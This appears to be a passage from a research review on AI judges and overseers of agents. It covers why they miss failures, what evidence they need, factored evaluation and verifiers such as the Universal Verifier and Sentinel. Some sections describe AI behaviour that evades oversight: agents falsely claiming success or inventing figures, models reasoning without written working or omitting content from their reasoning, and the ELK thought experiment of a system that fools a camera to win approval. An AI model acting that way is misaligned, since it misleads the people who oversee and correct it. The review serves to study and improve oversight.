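The example for the third category, "missed instruction details", appears to show a mistake about what happened, although the name suggests that the judge forgot part of the standard. A user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent only put it in the shopping cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had "purchased" it. If that explanation reflects how the judge reached its verdict, the judge applied the right requirement but was wrong about whether a purchase had happened. The designer would then need to fix how the judge reads events,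 because repeating the instruction more firmly wouldn't help.

In the fourth category, the judge misunderstands what an action is for. In one case, an agent found the travel time a user had asked about but reported the task as impossible. The judge noted that the time was on the screen and approved. It may have misunderstood the final action or treated finding the time as enough.

Newer judges are also lenient. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by agents using computers and phones. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task, and this was the most common error for every judge. The judges normally read the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions. Removing the text changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge did.

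When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's thoughts but kept its actions, 11.6% of the judges' verdicts changed, about half as many as when they removed both. Much of the text's influence therefore seems to come from the list of actions, which is proper evidence of what the agent did. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges lean on the agent's narrative, which would explain why a confident claim of success fools them, but these figures suggest a more limited effect.

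### Preferring detail to what the image shows

An overseer can also prefer an answer because it contains more detail. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. One question was what a park is called. The correct answer was that the image doesn't show the name, while the other answer gave an invented name and described it as carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, even though it answered that the image didn't reveal the name when given the question directly.

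To measure this preference, they asked GPT-4o, without showing it the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed. They then compared how often judges agreed with people on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and on pairs where they preferred the other one. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the first group and only 26.3% of the second, much worse than guessing.

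Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of the gap, which shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points when the researchers used only pairs of similar length. The problem is hard to see in GPT-4o's overall benchmark score of 66.5%, because the less informative answer was better in only 32% of pairs.

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1.0 point on this benchmark and 3.2 points on another. The drop could be small even if the judge uses images, because always choosing the more detailed answer would give the right verdict without the image in about two thirds of the first benchmark's pairs.

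Zou and colleagues interpret the errors as a failure to use what the judge can see. They say that judges often answer correctly when asked directly, but they give examples and no rate. Park and colleagues measured this and found that more than half of their judges' errors were of this kind.

In the park example, the judge might instead have known that the name was invented, counted this against the answer, and still decided that the extra detail outweighed it. The judging instructions asked for helpfulness, depth and detail as well as accuracy. This would be a misapplied standard, because people with the same instructions chose the other answer. Asking the judge what the image shows can't distinguish this from unused evidence, so the investigator would also have to ask whether an answer with an invented fact can ever be better than a correct one.

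Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one reference text, and compare the original answers with that text. GPT-4o's accuracy on the pairs where detail was misleading rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, and its overall accuracy rose to 75.8%. Writing the facts down first helped, but the judge still got more than half of the misleading pairs wrong. Sometimes it had left a false claim in the reference text. In other cases the reference text was accurate, but the judge still chose the false answer.

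### The studies side by side

The remaining entries in the table below are about overseers of agents. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a program that inspects the state of an application after the agent has finished. The program matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and the judge matched them on 95. When the judge's verdict differed from people's, it was often because success depended on logs or files that weren't visible on the screen.

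In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a verifier called Sauron that can search both an agent's log and the final state of its environment to decide whether a run meets each criterion in a written rubric. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, Sauron disagreed with people on only 65 of 2,586 criteria. In 62 of those 65, the disagreement was about how to read the criterion rather than what had happened. Sauron was stricter than the people in 48 cases. In 34 of these, it marked a criterion as unmet because of its literal wording or a single clause, while the people thought the run had met it overall.

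*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also describes judges that add requirements the rubric doesn't contain. The other main error it reports is treating partial evidence as proof that a run meets the whole criterion.

| Study | What the overseer saw | How explicit the standard was | Dominant failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and Song | 128 frames from 100 hours of video, with sound or transcript | Clear: milder visual errors are better | Missing evidence |
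| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | From one screenshot to the whole run, depending on the design | A short task instruction | False alarms with mixed causes |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen | The same | The same | Missed failures, stage mostly unclear |
| *AgentRewardBench* | The agent's text and the final page, as an image or text | A task instruction | Not counted |
| Sun and colleagues | Five screenshots and the agent's text | A task instruction | Accepting unfinished tasks, stage unclear |
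| Zou and colleagues | One image and two answers | Several criteria to balance | Unused evidence or misapplied standard |
| Park and colleagues | One image and two answers | Clear: only visual claims differ | Unused evidence, closely followed by misreading |
| *OpenComputer* | The agent's text and selected screenshots | A checklist | Missing evidence, not counted |
| Sanayei and colleagues | Any part of the log and final state, on request | A detailed rubric | Misapplied standard, usually too strict |
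| *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* | Research and coding agents' work | A rubric | Partial evidence accepted, or requirements added |
| Anthropic's review of Claude Code's classifier | The user's messages and the agent's commands | A written policy, but consent often implied | Misjudged consent |

### Does long evidence make perception the main problem?

In the table, perception seems to fail most when the evidence is long or scattered, as in PlaylistEval, and judgment seems to fail most when the evidence is short and permission is ambiguous, as in Claude Code. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can find the faulty steps in an agent's work, offers some support. Judges' accuracy at locating the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower on the longest quarter of runs. But long runs may also involve harder tasks, and the drop doesn't show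 whether perception or judgment failed.

Sauron doesn't fit the pattern. A typical run in its main test had 53 logged events, and the evidence was split between the log and the final state, but nearly all of its disagreements with people were about the rubric. The image judges don't fit either. They had only one picture to look at and didn't have to decide whether anything was permitted, yet nearly half of the errors that Park and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were misreadings.

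The overseer's access to the deciding fact explains these results better than length does. When Sanayei and colleagues stopped Sauron from reading the log, its F1 score on a smaller test set fell from 0.96 to 0.81. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unmet criteria the verifier caught with the share of its objections that were right.) The model and the rubric stayed the same, so the loss came from the missing evidence.

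*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar test in which two AI judges, Codex and Claude, looked for runs a benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. Without screenshots, Codex found 8 such runs instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

In the Heron case, an overseer that could search the log for every deletion and look up each folder's owner might handle a thousand-step log well, but it would still fail on a three-line log that left out the owner.

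Sauron's results also show that a detailed rubric doesn't end disputes about the standard. Its runs had 26 criteria on average, and a strict reader can take the wording of any of them too literally. The study treats the human labels as correct, so some of the 62 disputes might be cases where Sauron's reading was better.

A failure's share of the errors in these studies also doesn't show how common it is. Disputes about the rubric made up 95% of Sauron's disagreements but affected only 2.4% of all criteria. Reasoning errors made up 16% of the coded errors in PlaylistEval. If that share holds for the best judge, which was wrong on 24.6% of pairs, reasoning errors affected about 4% of all pairs. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but when most of an overseer's errors are in judgment, the reason may be that its perception already works well.

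The opposite results for GPT-5-mini and Qwen suggest that the choice of model matters too. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, three leading models had similar overall scores but mostly made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. A designer who changes the model therefore has to diagnose the errors again, even if the evidence, the rubric and the overall accuracy stay the same.

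## Choosing the evidence an overseer is given

An overseer can only tell two cases apart if it receives different evidence for them. Suppose the agent from the Heron case runs at two companies and deletes /shared/heron-cache at both. Only Heron uses the folder at the first company, while the mapping team also uses it at the second. The overseer should approve the first deletion and reject the second, but it receives the same input for both if the log shows only the command.

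Let *e*(*w*) be the evidence the overseer receives in situation *w*. If *e*(*w*₁) = *e*(*w*₂), the overseer has no basis for treating the two situations differently, however well it judges. If nine in ten folder deletions that look the same to the overseer are harmless, it can be right 90% of the time by approving them all, but it will miss every harmful one. A hint, such as the word "shared" in the path, helps only to the extent that it predicts who uses the folder.

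Before they build anything, designers can check whether the overseer's evidence would let it tell if each condition in the standard holds. For each condition, they can write two cases that differ only in whether it holds, then compare the exact inputs the overseer would receive. If the inputs match, they need to add evidence or send such cases to someone who can find out more.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies the same principle to the logs that organisations keep for legal oversight. A record can answer a question only if its content determines the answer. An ordinary action log, which lists what an agent did, when, and whether it had permission, fails this test for some basic questions:

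| Question | What the log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | The agent sent something | The type of data and whether the destination was external |
| Could a person have stepped in? | The action ran | Who had the power to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did confidential information cross an internal barrier? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
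| Was the agent's authority valid? | The agent used it | Its scope, when it began and whether anyone had revoked it |

A longer or tamper-proof log doesn't help if it leaves out these facts. The barrier question also shows why watching each agent separately may not be enough. One agent may be allowed to read a confidential deal document and another to message the trading desk, so neither does anything wrong on its own. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls such cases context-fragmented violations, because each department's agent holds only part of the relevant knowledge. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts fail to answer these questions from ordinary logs, but hasn't reported results.

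### The same judges with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), all of the company Hosho, measured how much worse judges perform when they lack the material an answer should be consistent with. In one example, a user wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

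The main experiments compared judges with and without the source, keeping the model, instructions and scoring the same. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. They also had the judges locate errors in assistants' answers and calculated F1 scores from the overlap with errors that people had marked.

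| Test | Judge | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on claims | Range across all three judges | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| F1 for locating errors | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| F1 for locating errors | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| F1 for locating errors | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus, the strongest of the three models, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the mid-tier Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored only 0.217 without the source, well below Gemini's 0.336 with it. A newer model might have learned more about building costs, but it would still lack the contents of the three passages. Using the stronger model did help locate errors once it had the source, so it makes sense to supply the evidence first and then pay for a better judge.

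Judges that lack evidence can be too strict. When Gemini checked news summaries without the original article, it flagged 80% of the correct sentences. With the article, it flagged only 31% of them, although it also caught slightly fewer of the false ones. But having the source doesn't always help. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and on translations from English, it lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 to 11 points.

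For some of these results, including those for news summaries and translations, a small language model decided whether a judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked. On one dataset, the source no longer helped judges find errors when the matching rule was stricter. The scores in the table don't depend on the small model.

Most of the study's quantitative predictions from theory also failed. Kumar and colleagues drew on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, to write 83 testable predictions before running the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. The broad gap between informed and uninformed judges held up much better than the theory's finer predictions, and it is the finding designers can most safely rely on.

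### Material that makes a judge worse

Many evaluation teams already have a reference answer for each task, so it is tempting to give the judge that in place of the source, or alongside it. Kumar and colleagues tried both with the news summaries, using a correct summary that a person had written:

| What the judge received with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
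|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Both | 0.618 | 70% |

This is probably because an article has many good summaries, each leaving different things out. A true sentence looks unsupported if the reference omits it, and the judge seems to rely on the reference even when it also has the article. The result reversed on questions with a single correct answer, where a judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.852 with the source material. For Heron, the log of an earlier approved clean-up would be a poor reference, because an agent can clear temporary files properly in many ways.

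A wrong document did harm too. When the researchers replaced the true source with one from another task, the judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the true source. Placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering the share of errors the judge found from 92% to 87%.

Even the user's question can mislead an overseer. In one test, a judge without the source wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question with the answer, but 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and flag any that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the whole cause.

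A judge can find nearly as many errors without seeing the whole source. When the researchers gave it only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it kept 98% of its recall (the share of real errors it finds). However, false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. The Universal Verifier similarly picks relevant screenshots for each criterion.

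This kind of selection works less well for things the agent left out. If the agent's summary mentions only /heron/tmp, a search for the log entries closest to the summary may miss the deletion of the shared folder. The log also has no entry for the agent's failure to ask the mapping team. For an overseer of agents, it would be safer to select evidence by the policy's conditions as well as by the agent's claims, for example by retrieving every deletion and every message to a folder's owner.

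Summarizing the source is riskier than selecting parts of it. When Kumar and colleagues had the judge restate long documents before evaluating summaries of them, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were largely faithful.

### Acting on an uninformed judge's reports

A judge's mistakes do more damage when another system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues gave two small language models tasks with requirements that a program could check, such as length or format. A judge reported what was wrong with each of 1,080 responses, and the model that had written the response revised it. The program then counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revised responses met:

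| What the model received | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| A report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no report | 87% |
| A report from a judge that also saw the task | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

Before revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements. The uninformed judge's reports led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that they had already met. With no report, they fixed 98 and broke 56. On a subset of 300 responses, three rounds of uninformed reports lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 68%, and the share fell in every round.

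This judge hadn't seen the task, and few real judges know so little. In a more realistic follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but none of the requirements, as if a developer had put them in separate instructions. Its reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. On a question-answering test, correct answers fell from 77% to 73% after reports from a judge that hadn't seen the source, but they also fell to 74% when the model was told to revise without a report. That test doesn't show that the reports were worse than a plain instruction to revise. On the main test, informed reports weren't much better than none, so a designer should compare any feedback loop with that plain instruction.

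### Policies that depend on hidden facts

Even a complete record of what an agent saw and did can lack the fact that determines whether an action broke a policy. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study user-requested actions that look appropriate but break a policy because of facts missing from the agent's context. In one case, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The agent shares all three files, but one of them, "Team Reference Sheet", is a staffing plan that only HR and managers may see. Nothing in the file listing shows this, so an overseer that reads only the agent's log has no more reason to object than the agent did.

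Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases of this kind and 60 permitted ones, then ran five models on them. The models broke policy in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. The models had instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rate.

When Wu and Gong added the organisation's general rules to the instructions, the overall rate fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. It was 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but still 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models now had the standard but still lacked information about which files and people it applied to. Some of the improvement may have come from general caution. The error rates for permitted cases count only violations, so they don't show how many needless refusals such caution may have caused.

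Sentinel, the checking program that Wu and Gong built, gets the missing facts from a model of the organisation. This is a graph of people, documents, projects and groups, with labels such as who may read a document and whether a contact is still active. When the agent tries to share the onboarding folder, Sentinel works as follows:

1. It translates the action into changes to the graph, here a flow of data from each file to David Liu.
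2. It applies those changes to a temporary copy.
3. It checks the copy against seven rules, one of which covers who may receive restricted documents.
4. It allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. Here it blocks the action, because an HR document would reach an engineer.

Sentinel also tracks what the agent has read. If the agent reads a confidential quarterly report and later emails a combined summary to an outside partner, Sentinel blocks the email, even though the agent was allowed to read the report.

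On the completed runs, Sentinel's verdicts were right 93.0% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a simpler program that searched the visible text for signs such as salary terms and sums of money. The test favoured Sentinel, because Wu and Gong had written the cases and the rules and had made sure the graph contained every fact it needed. In a further test, Sentinel caught every violation when it had the full graph. When they randomly removed 10% of the people and documents, it caught 87% on average, and when they removed half, it caught 52%. Removing a single well-connected outside contact lowered the share caught by 23 points, while 8 of the 26 most relevant entries made no difference when removed one at a time. A company could therefore start its graph with the contacts and documents that its agents use most.

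An agent's own actions can also make a model of the organisation out of date. In an example from *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee. The assignment also changes the equipment's priority, but the tool's reply omits this change, and a later transfer that looks fine breaks policy.

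Their system looks for hidden rules like this one. It searches past runs for unexplained changes, proposes an action that might have caused them, tests the idea in a fresh copy of the environment, and keeps only the rules that these tests support. On a benchmark of office workflows, the rate of tasks completed without breaking policy was 5 to 15 percentage points higher with this system than with the strongest competing method of improving an agent from experience. Its policy checker can also request more information before it approves an action, so it doesn't have to guess when a fact is missing.

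### The agent's reasoning as evidence

An agent's written reasoning can inform an overseer but also mislead it, which is why Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the agent's prose. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A designer can test for both effects by running the overseer on the same cases with and without the reasoning and counting missed failures separately from false alarms.

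This source of evidence is also shrinking. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommended monitoring models' reasoning but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. By December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was finding signs of decline in its tests of new models. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

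One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down to solve a hard problem. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A plan of similar difficulty might therefore never appear in the model's written reasoning, though this doesn't show that the model hides bad behaviour. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when researchers tell them to, but they struggle to keep this up over very long reasoning. AISI has no figures on how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

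The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction, a basic aim of training, to stronger unwritten reasoning. It also finds that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. An overseer that depends on written reasoning today needs evidence that can replace it, such as the commands the agent ran and the state of the system afterwards.

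### When every reading looks good

Adding evidence works only if the deciding fact appears somewhere the designer can look. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which it may not. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses one whose predicted footage people would approve. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. If the footage looks the same, people will approve both.

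In the Heron case, the log left out the folder's owner by accident. But the vault system searches for actions that look good on camera, so it may choose exactly the actions that the camera fails to expose. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. For the overseers that companies run now, a practical precaution is to take at least some evidence from a source the agent can't alter.

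Christiano and colleagues would rather get the fact from the AI system itself. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. They consider training an added component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from this internal information. People can provide reliable answers for training only in simple cases they fully understand.

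At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. They agree in every case that people can label correctly, so the training data can't separate them, just as the log couldn't separate the two companies' deletions. They differ when the footage fools people, which is when the answer matters. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator fits the data better, because it repeats their mistake.

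The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the report, later offered prizes for solutions. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. For every training method the center's researchers had thought of, they could describe a model that would give clearly wrong answers despite having the information to answer correctly. They left open whether such models would arise in practice.

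## Dividing an evaluation into smaller questions

Factored evaluation splits one broad question into several narrower ones. An overseer answers each question separately, and a rule or a further model call combines the answers into a verdict. In symbols, *a*ᵢ = A(*q*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ) and *v* = C(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where A is the overseer, *q*ᵢ is a question, *e*ᵢ is the evidence supplied for it, *a*ᵢ is the answer, C is the combining step and *v* is the verdict. The designer has to choose the questions, the evidence and the combining step, and each choice can go wrong.

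For Heron, an overseer could start with perception and ask which folders the agent deleted, who kept files in them, and whether the agent asked those people. It could then judge whether the policy allows the deletion, given those answers. But some smaller questions still mix the two stages. "Did the agent delete only files it was allowed to delete?" is narrower than the full verdict, yet a wrong answer could come from either perception or judgment.

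### Early experiments

In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested whether people who each saw only a small part of an argument could evaluate it together. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and built a tree of subclaims and quotes to support the claim. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine the tree. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. If any step looked unlikely, the whole claim failed.

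Judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. With two-level trees, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. However, Ought picked the cut-offs for this result after seeing the data. Judges disagreed so widely about the same steps that other cut-offs lowered accuracy from 69% to as low as 55%.

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, gave a similar job to language models. Their method splits a summary into claims, estimates the probability *p*ᵢ that the source supports each one, and multiplies the results to get the probability that the whole summary is correct:

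P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

On a test set of 4,000 items, ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it checked each claim in its own prompt, and 63.3% when it listed and checked the claims in a single prompt. GPT-4 gained only 0.7 percentage points, scoring 76.2% with the method and 75.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

Separate prompts can also keep misleading material away from a question. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that broke multiple-choice questions into subquestions and answered each in a fresh context, without the original question. Misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 11.3 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When the model wrote and answered its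 subquestions in one context, accuracy fell by 16.0 points, so the protection came from the separation rather than the question-and-answer format. An agent's confident summary is a similar cue, and an overseer can work out who owned a folder without reading the summary.

With fresh contexts, the final answers also depended more on the written steps. Mistakes planted in the reasoning changed the final answer 33.6% of the time with fresh contexts and 9.6% with ordinary reasoning. This should help an overseer that tends to ignore evidence it has already stated, but it also makes a mistake in the record more likely to affect the verdict. Without misleading cues, fresh contexts lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 81.8%.

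Lists of criteria have since become common. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, attributes the change partly to the fact that a single score doesn't show the reasons for it. Many judges still read the whole list at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's answer on one criterion can shift with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the response under evaluation stays the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives its judges one criterion at a time in its main runs. This guards against halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others.

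### How the Universal Verifier divides a web task

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues released in April 2026, is one of the most developed examples. It evaluates a web agent's run as follows:

1. It writes criteria from the user's request alone, before it sees the run. Some are conditional, such as a fallback that matters only if the preferred product is out of stock.
2. It scores the criteria using only the agent's action history.
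3. It rates every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each.
4. It extracts the evidence that each selected screenshot offers on its criterion.
5. It removes conditional criteria that turned out not to apply, and compares the assumptions behind the others with what the screenshots show.
6. It scores the criteria again with the visual evidence, which overrides anything the agent claimed.
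7. It searches for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
8. It decides separately whether the agent achieved the user's goal, then lists the points where the run failed.

Early versions wrote and scored the criteria in one model call, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already satisfied. Writing the criteria first removes this bias. Scoring twice helps expose invented claims. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%.

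The verifier reports a process score and an outcome. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned on the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything right until a login wall stops it, and then reports the problem, can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. An agent asked only to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor fails on outcome if it also puts the sensor in the shopping cart, because of that side effect.

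Much of the work went into the criteria. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an older version included criteria for ticket prices, an event link and Spotify links, none of which the user had requested. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but without those criteria it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria produced about half of the gain in agreement with people during development.

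They also tried to avoid deducting points repeatedly for the same mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. It chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. This makes the scores more useful for diagnosis, because each deduction corresponds to a separate fault.

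All this takes many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and 3 criteria needs about 65.

### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's judgments with human labels on 140 runs labeled by their own annotators and 106 labeled by outside annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Each cell below gives the in-house result and then the outside one.

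| Judge and model | Kappa | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |
| WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |

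The Universal Verifier almost never accepts a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of successful ones, which is the highest false-alarm rate in the table on the outside runs. This trade-off is better suited to training, where rewarding failed runs teaches the agent to fail, than to measuring how often an agent succeeds.

Both kappas probably overstate how well the verifier agrees with people. Its designer tuned it over 32 rounds using the in-house runs, and the annotators of those runs followed the same principles that the designer built into the verifier. The outside annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output, then read its verdict and reasons and judged again. The kappa of 0.58 is based on their second judgments. With their first judgments, kappa was 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had called successful. The annotators' first judgments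 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57. The finding that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on people having read its reasons.

After seeing those reasons, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. The annotators may have missed real failures the first time, or the verifier may have persuaded them to accept a stricter reading.

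One annotator's comments suggest that both happened. In one run, a user had asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator trusted the agent's search because its filters were right, but the verifier flagged a cheaper listing in the same results. The annotator had missed it, as anyone can check on the screenshot. In another run, the agent listed services at several UPS locations that sounded normal for UPS but appeared in no screenshot. The annotator had missed this too, but whether a plausible, unsupported detail should fail the whole run is a question about the standard.

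If the reasons had only drawn attention to plain facts, the two annotators should have agreed with each other more afterwards. Their raw agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53, so the evidence is inconclusive.

*Factored Verification*, a blog post by Elicit, where George and Stuhlmüller both worked, reports that people at first missed over half of the real errors in a small sample of summaries and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. They agreed with 66% of GPT-4's complaints, so a model can't persuade people of everything it flags, at least when those people are researchers who built the system.

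A better test would give some annotators deliberately false criticisms in the same confident style and count how many they accept. Others could be told only which screenshots are relevant, with no verdict. If this second group changed their minds about as often as people who read the full reasons, most of the original changes were probably corrections.

### When a simple judge does better

The results of Wang and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. On their 931 runs by phone agents, they compared a simple baseline of their own with a judge that divides each task. This judge has a model list the "essential states" that a successful run must reach, then looks for each one in a sliding window of screenshots. The baseline makes one model call with the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots.

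| Model | Essential-states judge | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.7% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 81.9% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3% | 86.0% |

With GPT-5-mini, the baseline also used less than a fifth as many tokens. WebJudge, which first extracts key points from the task and then rates each screenshot separately, came closer, at 87.6%, but used 20 times as many tokens as the baseline.

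The combining rule explains part of the difference. The essential-states judge accepts a run only if it finds every state. With GPT-5-mini, it missed about 6% of failures but rejected 36% of successful runs, while the baseline missed 14% and rejected 5%. The Universal Verifier is similarly strict. When Wang and colleagues required only 80% of the states, the judge's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 81.2%, still well below the baseline's.

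Run length probably matters too. Only 1.3% of the phone runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the baseline nearly always saw the whole run. Dividing the evidence can't help much when one prompt already holds all of it. The Universal Verifier's designers worked on longer web tasks and found that a judge given too many screenshots at once missed the important ones.

The two studies also used different comparison judges. Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with the WebVoyager evaluator, which doesn't see the agent's actions, and with WebJudge, which did worse than the simple baseline in the phone study. Neither team ran the other's judge. A single well-written prompt with all the actions and screenshots might do nearly as well as the Universal Verifier on many of the verifier's own test runs.

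The quality of the questions may matter most. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reports on the security of invented cloud systems. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, they knew which reports were correct. Six hand-written checks accepted 96% of correct reports and caught every flawed one. Twelve model-written checks also caught every flawed report, but accepted only 4% of the correct ones. Most of the false alarms came from checks that required something the task didn't, such as a recommendation to turn off anonymous access.

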